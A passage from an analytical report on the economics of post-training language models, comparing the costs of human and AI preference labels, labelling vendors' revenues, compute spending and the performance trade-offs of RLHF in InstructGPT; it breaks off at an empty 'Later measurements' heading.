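The researchers acknowledge that they left out the cost of training human labellers, the difference between experts and crowdworkers, and the cost of setting up AI labelling. They also priced the AI labels at GPT-4's rates, although PaLM 2 produced them. To choose their instructions for the AI judge, they needed 3,000 to 4,000 human-labelled examples per task. Buying 3,500 at $4.69 each would cost about $16,400, three times as much as the AI labels.

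Most of the missing costs on the human side grow with the number of labels. At $4.69, a human comparison costs 82 times as much as an AI one, so the 67-cent estimate probably understates the saving on a large project. The missing costs on the AI side are mostly fixed, so they matter more on a small project. A month of an engineer's time costs $33,000, at $400,000 a year including overheads, which would cancel more than half of the saving on the 92,000 summaries at the list price.

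### Results with AI labels

Cheap labels save money only if the resulting model is as good. Lee and colleagues trained models on the same pairs of answers, labeled by either humans or an AI, and human evaluators compared the resulting models with a supervised model.

| Test | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the supervised model's | 71% | 73% |
| The same, corrected for length | 59% | 61% |
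| Helpful answers preferred to the supervised model's | 63% | 64% |
| The same, corrected for length | 61% | 61% |
| Answers rated harmless | 88% | 76% |

Evaluators chose the model trained on AI labels over the one trained on human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue. Neither figure differed significantly from an even split.

This is good evidence that AI labels can replace human ones for fairly simple tasks and small models. The researchers trained only the smallest version of PaLM 2. The result is weaker evidence about the best use of human feedback, because the human labels came from public datasets of other companies' model outputs, so the human side of the comparison lacked on-policy data.

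The study's AI judge matched human choices on summaries 78% of the time, compared with 73–77% agreement between people, but the researchers tested it only on pairs where the human labeller had been highly confident, which are easier. On unseen human comparisons of summaries, a reward model trained on human labels was right 79.3% of the time, against 74.2% for one trained on AI labels. The gap was wider for helpful dialogue, at 76.0% against 67.8%. Evaluators still found the final models equally good, so a reward model's accuracy is an unreliable guide to how useful the labels it was trained on were.

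A weaker judge saves money but makes more mistakes. Agreement on summaries fell from 78.0% with the largest version of PaLM 2 to 73.8% with a smaller one and 62.7% with the smallest. In a 2026 lecture, *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-Training Methods*, Lambert argues that AI-generated data for post-training only worked once models as capable as GPT-4 arrived. But on the narrower task of summarising, evaluators preferred a model trained with the smallest judge's labels to the supervised one 68% of the time.

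### The price at newer rates

The cost of an AI label depends on the price of tokens and how many the judge generates. The table applies Lee and colleagues' token counts to the launch prices of two Anthropic models from late 2025. The last column assumes the judge generates 1,000 tokens of reasoning per label instead of 61.

| Price per million tokens (input / output) | Short explanation | 1,000 tokens of reasoning |
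|---|---|---|
| $30 / $60 (GPT-4, 2023) | 5.7 cents | 17 cents |
| $5 / $25 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 1.1 cents | 5.8 cents |
| $1 / $5 (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 0.2 cents | 1.2 cents |

The price per label has fallen by a factor of five to 25 since 2023 if the model writes a short explanation. If a developer has the more expensive model reason at length, a label costs about as much as it did in 2023, though the judgment is probably better.

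Even at 5.8 cents per comparison, a developer can afford to replace AI labels whenever the model changes. The five rounds of 100,000 comparisons that cost $2.34 million with human labels would cost about $29,000 with AI labels.

Some comparisons don't need a judge. Lambert's example is a request for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence must start with the letter g. The developer has a model write one poem with that rule and one without it, then pairs both with the full request. The first poem is the preferred answer by construction, so the developer pays only to generate the two answers.

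### A thousand curated examples

Using fewer but better demonstrations can also save money. *LIMA* (2023) reports that fine-tuning on 1,000 carefully chosen examples gave "remarkable, competitive results" on a wide range of prompts. The model was Meta's LLaMA with 65 billion parameters, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes. InstructGPT used roughly 13,000 examples. The result fits OpenAI's view that fine-tuning mostly brings out abilities a model gained in pretraining.

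Training would take 0.15 petaflop/s-days of compute, or only about $29 at the rate used earlier, if every example filled a 2,048-token window and the model went through the set 16 times, as InstructGPT did with its demonstrations.

The labour may cost much more than the small number of examples suggests. 1,000 demonstrations cost $22,500 if each takes half an hour at $30 an hour, plus 50% overhead. But if researchers on $200 an hour spend two hours finding, writing and checking each one, they cost $400,000. *LIMA* acknowledges that building such examples takes significant mental effort and is hard to scale.

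The method also has a limit on quality, and *LIMA* describes its model as less robust than commercial products. The model usually gave good answers, but an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could often produce a weak one. A small dataset can show a model what a good answer looks like without covering every situation in which the model might fail. For a developer with millions of users, those failures may be the main reason to pay for more feedback.

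### Copying a stronger model

A developer can also have a stronger model write the demonstrations. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford used this method to train Alpaca. They started with 175 tasks written by people, had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generate 52,000 instructions and answers for less than $500, and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA for less than $100. The generated examples cost about a cent each, while the same number of human demonstrations at $22.50 each would have cost $1.17 million.

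Imitating a stronger model was less effective than it first seemed. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models with up to 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT. Crowdworkers rated the models' answers as competitive with ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge and programming, the models closed little of the gap with ChatGPT unless the training data covered those tasks closely. They learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style much more readily than its abilities. Using a better base model helped more than adding imitation data.

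Much of the evidence that alignment is cheaper than scale comes from labellers' preferences. If labellers reward style, a model trained cheaply to imitate a stronger one can appear to close a gap that would take expensive pretraining to close.

Training a smaller model on a stronger one's outputs, known as distillation, has since produced real gains in ability. DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller models on about 800,000 examples that it had prepared while developing R1. One of them, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, while the same base model reached only 47% when trained with reinforcement learning instead. The competition has only 30 problems, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

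These findings are compatible. Alpaca's data was mostly short answers on many subjects, whereas DeepSeek included long worked solutions in its data and discarded those that reached the wrong answer. The smaller models trained on DeepSeek's data could therefore learn a method for solving the kind of problem in the test.

Creating the data cost DeepSeek about $10,000 in computing, or just over a cent per example. It was that cheap only because someone had already paid for the stronger model, and a developer at the frontier has no stronger model to copy.

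### Noise and bias

Lambert's rule of thumb, as his textbook's publisher, Manning, summarises it, is that human preference data is high in noise and low in bias, while AI preference data is low in noise and high in bias. Noise here means mistakes that vary from one labeller to the next, and bias means mistakes that all go in the same direction.

Taking the majority of several labels for the same comparison can cancel out random errors. At the accuracy estimated earlier for InstructGPT's labellers, the majority of five labels is right 97% of the time. But if an AI judge is right 78% of the time and always makes the same mistakes, the majority of its labels is still right only 78% of the time, however many are collected.

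Lee and colleagues got a similar result when they sampled 16 explanations per comparison and averaged the resulting preferences. This took 16 times as many runs of the judge, but the judge's agreement with people fell from 78% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on how varied the explanations were.

A reward model trained on many comparisons averages out noise in the labels, but it still learns the judge's biases. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards whatever those biases favour. A judge that slightly prefers long answers can therefore produce a model that writes far too much.

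Human labels have biases too. Lambert warns that labellers can favour flattering or long answers and give too much weight to how an answer begins. These preferences are seldom part of the labelling instructions, so even careful workers can have them.

### Sending the hard cases to people

Lee and colleagues found no benefit from simply pooling human and AI labels, though combining them should help because people and AI judges make different kinds of mistakes. When they trained a reward model on both, evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to the supervised model's 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone. The difference wasn't significant.

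Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, got better results by choosing which comparisons people should label. Their method works as follows:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model trains on the labels.
2. The reward model scores both answers in each pair. A large gap in favour of GPT-4o's choice suggests that the label is right.
3. If the reward model strongly prefers the other answer, the method reverses the label automatically.
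4. People label pairs from the uncertain region between these extremes, where GPT-4o makes many mistakes.
5. A new reward model trains on the human labels, repeated to give them more weight, together with the AI labels most likely to be right. The process then starts again from step 2.

On Anthropic's dialogue data, accuracy rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o alone to 89.6% when people labelled only 6% of the pairs. On summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% when people labelled 7%. Five rounds without any human labels barely changed accuracy, so the improvement came from the human labels. Having people label the same number of randomly chosen pairs helped far less.

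Models trained on the mixed labels also did slightly better than those trained only on human labels. On the dialogue task, they beat the supervised model 58.1% of the time, compared with 55.7% for full human labelling and 49.2% for AI labels alone. An AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged these comparisons, so they are weaker evidence of what people prefer.

For the earlier example of 100,000 usable comparisons, this would cut the bill from $469,000 to about $34,000: $5,700 for AI labels and $28,000 for 6,000 human ones. People may take longer to label the uncertain pairs. At 15 minutes each instead of five, the total would be $90,000, still a saving of about 80%. The saving would shrink further if people disagreed about these pairs and each needed several votes. Xu and colleagues used datasets that already had human labels, so their experiments don't test how hiring people to label the hardest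 pairs would work in practice.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used human labels to guide AI labelling on a much larger scale. Annotators checked a small part of a collection of public comparisons. Language models then labelled other pairs, using similar human-checked examples as a guide. The final dataset had 26 million comparisons, which would cost about $122 million at $4.69 each. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on this dataset outscored the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters, on all seven benchmarks.

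In a smaller experiment, filtering new data with language models alone raised the reward model's average score by only 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. Lee and colleagues' finding that AI labels work as well as human ones came from a different measure. Liu and colleagues tested reward models, and Lee and colleagues also found that human labels made those more accurate. The public data in the Skywork collection already contained many AI labels, which may be another reason AI filtering added little.

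The gain from human labels also depended on how much help the annotators had. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, the score rose by 0.4 points, less than the difference of up to 0.6 points the researchers found between batches of data. It rose by 1.1 points when annotators also had AI-written guidance for each example, and by 3.2 when they could use search engines and AI assistants to check facts and code. A developer who pays for quick, unaided judgments may therefore get little more from people than from a language model.

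Studies of content moderation, where labellers sort items into fixed categories, also report large savings. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) finds that splitting the work between people and models run on the company's own machines cuts labelling costs by 25 to 79%, depending on the type of content. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compares hate-speech classifiers trained on human labels with classifiers trained on 25,000 AI labels. The AI labels cost under $100, compared with up to $400 for the human labels, and gave better results with three of the four underlying models. Categories such as hate speech are easier to define than what makes one answer better than another, so these results may not carry over fully to preference data.

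### What developers still buy from people

Developers have not published how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people, and Lambert describes the balance between human and AI data as unknown. He says that, apart from preferences, human data is now used mainly for prompts and for tasks at the limit of what models can do.

Prompts are worth paying for because they determine which subjects the model is trained on. An AI judge can compare answers to any question it receives, but it can't predict what customers will ask next year. On the hardest tasks, the judge may not be able to identify the right answer, and more cheap labels won't fix that, so these tasks call for the expensive expert work described earlier. Lee and colleagues likewise think trained human experts should remain the gold standard in fields such as medicine, law and employment, where a biased judge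 could do serious harm.

Developers with popular products can also collect human judgments from their users without paying a vendor. They can show users two answers and ask which is better, or add thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. But users don't follow labelling guidelines, and some companies use users' choices only to evaluate models.

Testing is harder to automate than labeling. If the same AI judge labels the training data and scores the final test, the judge's biases can make the product worse even as the score rises. Lee and colleagues paid people to check their results, with three raters for each of about 2,000 sets of answers. A developer that replaces all its human training labels with AI feedback still needs a budget for human evaluation.

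## The labelling bill against the compute bill

AI feedback lets a developer avoid much of the labelling bill, but the largest developers still pay for human labels. Their labelling bill is either three times their compute bill or a small fraction of it, depending on which computing is counted. The comparison is simplest for a single model, because both bills are for the same product.

### InstructGPT and Llama 2

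OpenAI never published what it paid InstructGPT's labellers, but the rates assumed earlier give a rough figure. Ranking six or seven answers cost about $12, so the 33,207 rankings cost about $405,000. The 12,725 demonstrations, at half an hour each, add $286,000. The total of roughly $690,000 is about three times the estimated $214,000 compute cost of the final InstructGPT runs, but only 6% of the estimated $12 million for GPT-3's final run.

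Llama 2 came out 18 months later with a much larger labelling bill. The estimates above put the cost of Meta's comparisons at $5.1 million to $10 million, and Lambert's corrected figure is about $8 million. Pretraining the whole Llama 2 family took roughly 3.3 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100. The table uses the $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour that Denain and Wu assume for the newer H800, and adds a $1 rate because the A100 is slower.

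| Price per GPU-hour | Pretraining compute | Labels ÷ compute, if labels cost $5.1 million | If $8 million | If $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $3.3 million | 1.5 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| $1.50 | $5.0 million | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| $2.00 | $6.6 million | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| $3.00 | $9.9 million | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

If the labels cost $8 million, they cost more than pretraining at any price below $2.42 per GPU-hour. Neither price is known well enough to say which bill was larger, but the two bills were clearly of similar size.

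Rental prices may also overstate what a company like Meta pays for computing. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that cost estimates for large training runs were about twice as high, on average, when based on cloud rental rates as when based on energy plus depreciation of the developer's own hardware during the run. Halving the $2 rate gives the first row of the table, where labels cost 2.4 times as much as computing at the central estimate.

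The cost of labels rose from about 6% of the final pretraining cost to around 100%, partly because Meta collected 43 times as many comparisons as OpenAI collected rankings, and partly because compute had become much cheaper. GPT-3's $12 million training cost works out to $3,300 per petaflop/s-day, compared with $194 for an H100 at the prices used earlier. The A100 falls somewhere in between.

### From under $1 million to over $50 million

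Comparisons are only part of the cost of post-training. In Interconnects' *The state of post-training in 2025*, Lambert guesses the total cost of post-training for three generations of Llama, mainly from staff numbers and data costs.

| Model | Cost of post-training | What the money paid for |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (early 2023) | Well under $1 million | Supervised fine-tuning only |
| Llama 2 (mid-2023) | About $10–20 million | 1.4 million comparisons, RLHF, supervised fine-tuning, safety work |
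| Llama 3.1 (mid-2024) | Over $50 million | Similar preference data, a team of about 200 people, larger models |

Human labels explain much of the first rise. At $8 million, the comparisons would make up 40 to 80% of Llama 2's total.

Preference data can't explain the Llama 3.1 bill, because Meta used a similar amount of it as before. If the comparisons again cost $8 million, they made up at most 16% of the bill. Staff probably account for most of it. Two hundred people at $400,000 a year each, the figure assumed earlier, cost $50 million in seven and a half months. Lambert also points to the compute that developers now use to generate, clean and check synthetic data.

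Post-training can be expensive even when a project buys no labels. The Allen Institute for AI bought no human data for Tülu 3, but Lambert, who worked on it, puts its cost at more than $1 million.

These are rough guesses, and they aren't all consistent. The same post gives a price of $5 to $20 per human preference label, which would put the cost of Llama 2's comparisons at $7 million to $28 million. The top of that range is more than Lambert's estimate for all of Llama 2's post-training.

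He also calls post-training "far cheaper than pretraining", which is hard to reconcile with Llama 2. At $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour, Meta's final pretraining runs cost $5 million to $10 million, no more than the low end of his post-training estimate. His claim makes more sense if pretraining also includes experiments and staff, as his post-training figures do. Both are large costs. For four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues attribute 29–49% of the development cost to research staff, 47–67% to hardware and the rest to energy. They don't list human labels separately.

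### Three times the cost of the final runs

Most developers publish neither their labelling bill nor their compute bill. In their ddkang post, Yuxuan Zhu and Daniel Kang got round this by adding up figures for the industry in 2024. For labels, they took the estimated revenues of large vendors, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox. For computing, they took the reported costs of the final runs behind six leading models:

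- Claude 3.5 Sonnet
- GPT-4o
- DeepSeek-V3
- Mistral Large
- Llama 3.1 405B
- Grok 2

The total cost of labelling was about 3.1 times the total cost of computing. Zhu and Kang conclude that human data is the main marginal cost of training a frontier model, and that it will hold back AI progress if the trend continues.

Their evidence for the trend is much weaker than the ratio itself. They report that labelling costs grew by a factor of 88 between 2023 and 2024, while compute costs grew by a factor of 1.3. Applied to the two totals, those factors would mean that labels cost only about 5% as much as computing in 2023:

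3.1 × 1.3 ÷ 88 = 0.046

Llama 2 came out that year, and its labels cost about as much as its pretraining. Such growth would also mean that a $1 billion market in 2024 had been worth just $11 million a year earlier, hardly more than Meta probably paid for the Llama 2 comparisons alone.

Zhu and Kang acknowledge that Mercor drives most of the increase and don't expect such growth to continue. But Mercor was far too small to have increased the vendors' combined total that much. Sacra, which estimates private companies' revenues, puts Mercor's annualized revenue at $1 million at the end of 2023 and $34.6 million at the end of 2024. Scale AI's revenue for 2024 was about $870 million. The factor of 88 may be an average of the vendors' growth rates, which would give a tiny company as much weight as a large one.

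### A hundred dollars an item

Zhu and Kang support the industry figure with two models whose developers disclosed training costs and the amount of data they used. MiniMax spent $500,000 on computing to train M1, a reasoning model, on about 140,000 samples. At an assumed $100 per sample, the data would cost $14 million, or 28 times as much. SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries, used $360 of computing and 600 annotated examples. At the same price, those examples would cost $60,000, or 167 times as much.

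The $100 is an assumed price for human labelling. MiniMax didn't itemise its data spending. Zhu and Kang point out that the data would still cost more than the computing at a tenth of that price. The two costs would be equal at $3.57 per sample for M1 and 60 cents for SkyRL-SQL.

But prices vary by much more than a factor of ten. M1's data would have cost $1,400 at the rate Stanford paid for Alpaca's machine-written examples, about a cent each, and $196 million at the $1,400 that a single fully recorded work task can sell for in China.

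MiniMax may not have paid human rates for all of M1's data. Denain and Wu cite a disclosure by Anthropic that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on, though this doesn't show where M1's data came from.

The computing costs are also limited to post-training. MiniMax spent $500,000 on reinforcement learning for a model it had already pretrained, and SkyRL-SQL likewise began with an existing model. The two cases are good evidence that new human data can cost more than the post-training computing that uses it, as InstructGPT's labels probably did, but they don't show that data costs more than building a model from scratch.

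### How the denominator reverses the answer

The two sides of the 3.1 ratio cover different things. Vendors' revenues include data for experiments, tests, models that were never released, and customers other than the six developers. The computing total covers only one successful run for each of six models.

Vendors' revenues understate the labelling bill because they leave out labellers whom developers hire directly, but leaving experiments out of the compute bill has a far larger effect. OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and only about $0.5 billion of that went to final training runs. A labelling bill of $1 billion would be twice the cost of the final runs but only a fifth of the total spent on R&D compute.

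The same correction works for the whole ratio, without knowing the dollar totals:

labels ÷ R&D compute = 3.1 × (final runs ÷ R&D compute)

The table applies the three shares that Denain and Wu estimated. The shares cover different periods, and of the companies they describe, only OpenAI developed any of the six models.

| Share of R&D compute that goes to final runs | Labels ÷ R&D compute |
|---|---|
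| 100% (no experiments) | 3.1 |
| 22.6% (MiniMax) | 0.70 |
| 12.3% (Z.ai) | 0.38 |
| 9.6% (OpenAI) | 0.30 |

Labels cost more than R&D compute only if final runs take up more than 32% of that compute. All three estimates are well below that share, although their margins of error are wide.

Denain and Wu warn that their shares measure spending, not the number of operations the chips perform. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, so research may account for a smaller share of operations than of spending. Spending is the right measure to compare with a labelling bill.

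In the individual cases too, labels cost less relative to compute when all R&D compute is counted. MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute in the year to September 2025, so the hypothetical $14 million for M1's data falls from 28 times the compute bill to 10% of it. If Meta's final runs made up 9.6–22.6% of the R&D compute behind Llama 2, all of that R&D compute cost $29–69 million at $2 an hour, and the $8 million of labels comes to 12–27% of it.

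A rare figure for one company's data budget supports this. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* says OpenAI forecast spending $500 million in a single year on acquiring training data, and less after that. This is about what OpenAI spent on final training runs in 2024 and a tenth of what it spent on R&D compute that year. "Training data" may include licensed text as well as labels, so the labelling bill alone could be smaller.

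Zhu and Kang say in a footnote that they mean marginal costs and have left out the research that comes before a final run. Their measure suits a developer that already has a working recipe and wants to know what the next model will cost. Their ratio is too high as an estimate of how much a laboratory spends on human judgment compared with computing.

### What vendors billed in 2026

Vendors have grown quickly since 2024, so the older comparisons could be out of date. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026. About 91% of that revenue came from companies that make foundation models, and Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

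The Information says Mercor's half-year revenue was up 70% "from all of last year", which puts revenue for the whole of 2025 at about $361 million. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, summarised the article for Chinese readers but misstated the 70% as growth over the same period a year earlier. Mercor would then have earned $361 million in the first half of 2025 alone, which is implausible for a company that began the year at an annualized $34.6 million and ended it at $760 million.

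Annualized revenue, or run rate, is a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12. Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* quotes Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, as saying that the run rate had reached $2 billion, double the level four months earlier. If the run rate had grown steadily from $760 million in December to $2 billion in June, revenue over those six months would have been about $690 million. The documents show $614 million, so the $2 billion figure may reflect an unusually good month. Sacra also lists a run rate of $3 billion for the end of October 2026, which looks like an optimistic forecast because Mercor told investors to expect $2.8 billion by December.

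A vendor's gross revenue is everything it bills, and its net revenue is what remains after it pays contractors. Investors care about net revenue, but developers pay the gross amount, so gross revenue is the figure to compare with compute spending. Outlook Business, citing Bloomberg, reports that 60–70% of Mercor's billings go to contractors. If contractors receive two-thirds, the vendor adds 50% to their pay, which happens to match the overhead assumed in the price formula for labels.

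What a labelling vendor keeps is easily confused with what it pays contractors. Inc. Russia, relaying a TechCrunch report, says that micro1, a smaller vendor, has gross annualized revenue of $500 million and net revenue of $150 million to $200 million. It also says that micro1 keeps 60–70% of the gross. But the net figures mean that micro1 keeps 30–40%, so the 60–70% must be the share that goes to contractors.

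Handshake, which began as a job site for graduates, has grown even faster than Mercor. The Information reports that its gross annualized revenue from AI training rose from $550 million in January to nearly $1 billion. A year earlier it was $5 million to $10 million. Sacra's *$1.1B/year Indeed for data labelers* (2026) puts the gross figure at $1.1 billion in April and the net figure at about $450 million.

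| Vendor | Annual revenue | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $2.0 billion | Gross run rate, June 2026 |
| Scale AI | $1.5 billion | Run rate, date and basis unclear |
| Surge AI | $1.2 billion | Revenue, year and basis unclear |
| Handshake | $1.1 billion | Gross run rate, April 2026 |
| micro1 | $0.5 billion | Gross run rate, 2026 |
| Total | $6.3 billion | |

The total combines different kinds of revenue from different dates, and both the Scale and Surge figures are Sacra's estimates. It leaves out smaller vendors and labellers whom developers hire directly, but includes some revenue from customers that don't build frontier models. The true figure is probably on the order of $6 billion a year.

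Compute bills are larger than labelling bills. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use. Mercor's gross revenue from its many customers in the first half of 2026 was about a tenth of that. At these rates, all five vendors together would bill about $3.2 billion in half a year, a little over half of the estimate for Anthropic.

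Adding OpenAI widens the gap. OpenAI expected in 2025 to spend up to $19 billion on training in 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*. With Anthropic's spending at its first-half pace, the total is about $31 billion a year. The five vendors' billings equal 20% of that total, which excludes computing at Google, Meta and xAI. Anthropic's figure includes everyday internal use of Claude, which isn't all research, and OpenAI's is an old forecast. Even if the true total were half as large, it would still be more than twice what the vendors bill.

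Labels make up an even smaller share of the whole development budget once salaries are included. OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development in 2025, according to audited figures reported by the Financial Times and relayed in The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). Even if OpenAI had been Mercor's only customer that year, Mercor's entire $361 million would have been less than 2% of that.

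Inc. Russia reports that some researchers think spending on data could one day match spending on computing. The fastest-growing vendors make this look closer than it is, because the market as a whole has grown less than they have. Scale AI's revenue grew much more slowly than Mercor's and Handshake's, from about $870 million in 2024 to the $1.5 billion run rate in the table. Anthropic's spending on computing for training, research and internal use rose almost fivefold in a year, from $1.20 billion in the first half of 2025.

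Revenue is also becoming a worse guide to how much human work developers buy. micro1 sells some ready-made datasets to several customers and keeps 80–90% of the price as gross margin. 茄子 reports that Mercor expects its gross margin to rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 56% in 2030, by which time it expects foundation-model companies to supply less than a third of its revenue. If Mercor is right, its revenue could keep growing quickly even if frontier laboratories stopped buying more human labour.

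### If authors were paid for pretraining text

In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) also argue that human data should cost more than compute, but they are writing about pretraining text. They estimate that paying people to write the training text from scratch for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024 would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models.

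They assumed that people write 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At that speed, a person writes 1,800 words an hour, so 1,000 words cost about $2.14.

The largest gap in the paper is well outside its headline range. Kandpal and Raffel put DeepSeek-V3's text at 6,000 times the cost of its training run, compared with 300 times for GPT-4. One can roughly reproduce the DeepSeek figure by treating each of the model's 14.8 trillion training tokens as a word:

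14.8 trillion ÷ 1,800 × $3.85 = $31.7 billion

This is about 6,000 times the $5.3 million that DeepSeek-V3's pretraining cost at $2 per GPU-hour. A token is usually shorter than a word, so counting words would lower the multiple somewhat. The multiple is so high mostly because DeepSeek trained its model unusually cheaply.

The wage and typing speed are deliberately low. At these rates the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560 to write, but its publisher spent $32 million on the 15th edition, excluding printing. Higher rates would widen the gap between the cost of text and the cost of computing. Eight of the ten companies that Kandpal and Raffel examined would have had to spend more than a tenth of their annual revenue on the text, and three more than their entire annual revenue.

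However, the cost of writing a text again isn't necessarily what its author is owed. Most authors wrote for other readers, some had already earned money from their work, and a developer that trains on an article doesn't use it up. Kandpal and Raffel consider a similar objection, in which a programmer learns something from a blog post, earns a promotion with it and owes the blogger nothing. They argue that companies building lucrative products on authors' work should still pay for it. Some already pay large publishers and Reddit for licences, but most authors receive nothing, and the courts have not settled whether American law requires payment.

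This argument points to the opposite conclusion about the cost of RLHF from Zhu and Kang's. They count labels that developers already pay for, which makes post-training look expensive beside pretraining. If developers also paid for the pretraining text, pretraining would cost far more and the labelling bill would stay the same. At Kandpal and Raffel's rates, GPT-3's 300 billion tokens would have cost about $640 million, and the estimated $690,000 for InstructGPT's labels would have been about 0.1% of that.

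## Costs after training: lost performance, longer answers and delay

Once a model is on sale, its developer pays for every query it answers. RLHF can lower this cost by letting a smaller model replace a larger one. It can also raise the cost if the model loses some of its ability or writes longer answers, and it can delay the model's first revenue.

### The saving on every query

Labellers preferred the small InstructGPT to a GPT-3 more than 100 times its size, so some customers could have switched to the small model. Suppose a query and its answer take 500 tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, the two models need:

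GPT-3: 2 × 175 billion × 500 = 1.75 × 10¹⁴ operations

small InstructGPT: 2 × 1.3 billion × 500 = 1.3 × 10¹² operations

The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model needs about 135 times fewer calculations per token than GPT-3. It also takes up 2.6 gigabytes of memory instead of 350, so it fits on one 80-gigabyte chip, while GPT-3 needs at least five.

After about 32 million such queries, the compute saved exceeds the 64.9 petaflop/s-days that OpenAI used to fine-tune its largest model. At the price per operation of GPT-3's training, each query saves about two-thirds of a cent. Recovering the whole cost of developing InstructGPT, which by Leike's guess was $2.5 million to $9.8 million at the central estimates, would therefore take 380 million to 1.5 billion queries. That is one to five months for a service with 10 million queries a day, but at least a century for an office tool with 10,000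 a day.

The small model is a poor substitute on several standard tests. The table gives scores from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* for prompts without worked examples. Scores in the first two rows measure word overlap with the correct answer, those in the third measure overlap with a reference translation, and those in the last are the percentage of correct choices.

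| Test | InstructGPT, 1.3 billion | GPT-3, 1.3 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a passage) | 45.5 | 52.0 | 64.3 |
| DROP (questions that need counting or arithmetic) | 14.7 | 17.7 | 27.5 |
| French to English translation | 25.8 | 30.7 | 38.9 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 55.2 | 54.9 | 78.1 |

On the first three tests, size accounts for two-thirds to three-quarters of the gap between the small InstructGPT and the large GPT-3, and fine-tuning accounts for the rest. This weakness would barely show in customers' overall preferences, because only 2.6% of their prompts asked questions about a supplied text.

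A developer can send the difficult queries to the large model, but this reduces the saving. If 10% of queries go to the 175-billion-parameter model, the average query costs about 1/9 of what it would if the large model answered everything, rather than 1/135.

OpenAI's newer models show a similar pattern. The company claims that GPT-6.2 Sol came within 0.5 points of GPT-6.2 Astra on a coding test at about a fifth of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). The gap is wider on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, where Astra scored 62 points at $4.00 per task and Sol scored 57 at $1.01, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). Preference training may have little to do with the saving, since the two models could differ in size, data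 or many other ways.

### InstructGPT's regressions

RLHF made the largest GPT-3 worse at some tasks it had done well. OpenAI reduced the decline by mixing pretraining text into reinforcement learning. The table shows scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, with and without worked examples in the prompt.

| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, no examples | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
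| SQuAD 2.0, with examples | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, no examples | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP, with examples | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English, no examples | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English, with examples | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

When the prompt contained examples, the pretraining text recovered all the lost performance on SQuAD and about three-quarters of it on DROP and translation. Without examples, it recovered 78% on SQuAD and 69% on translation, but only 15% on DROP.

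The DROP result may be due more to the form of the answers than to lost ability. DROP expects a number or a short phrase, so a model trained to write helpful sentences loses marks for the extra words. The model that had only supervised fine-tuning scored 15.8 without examples, far below GPT-3, but 35.9 with them, slightly above GPT-3. It could evidently still do the task once examples showed the expected format.

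OpenAI also tried a simpler remedy, raising the penalty for drifting from the starting model. In tests on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, even a penalty 100 times the usual one didn't restore the scores on SQuAD and DROP, and it made the answers score much lower on the reward model. When OpenAI trained that model for twice as long with the pretraining text, both scores fell slightly below GPT-3's.

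Training on the pretraining text probably used about 51 of the 60 petaflop/s-days of reinforcement learning, or about 1.4% of GPT-3's pretraining compute. With it, OpenAI avoided most of the performance loss. That is a lot of compute compared with the rest of RLHF, but worth using to keep the model from getting much worse at translation.

### Later measurements

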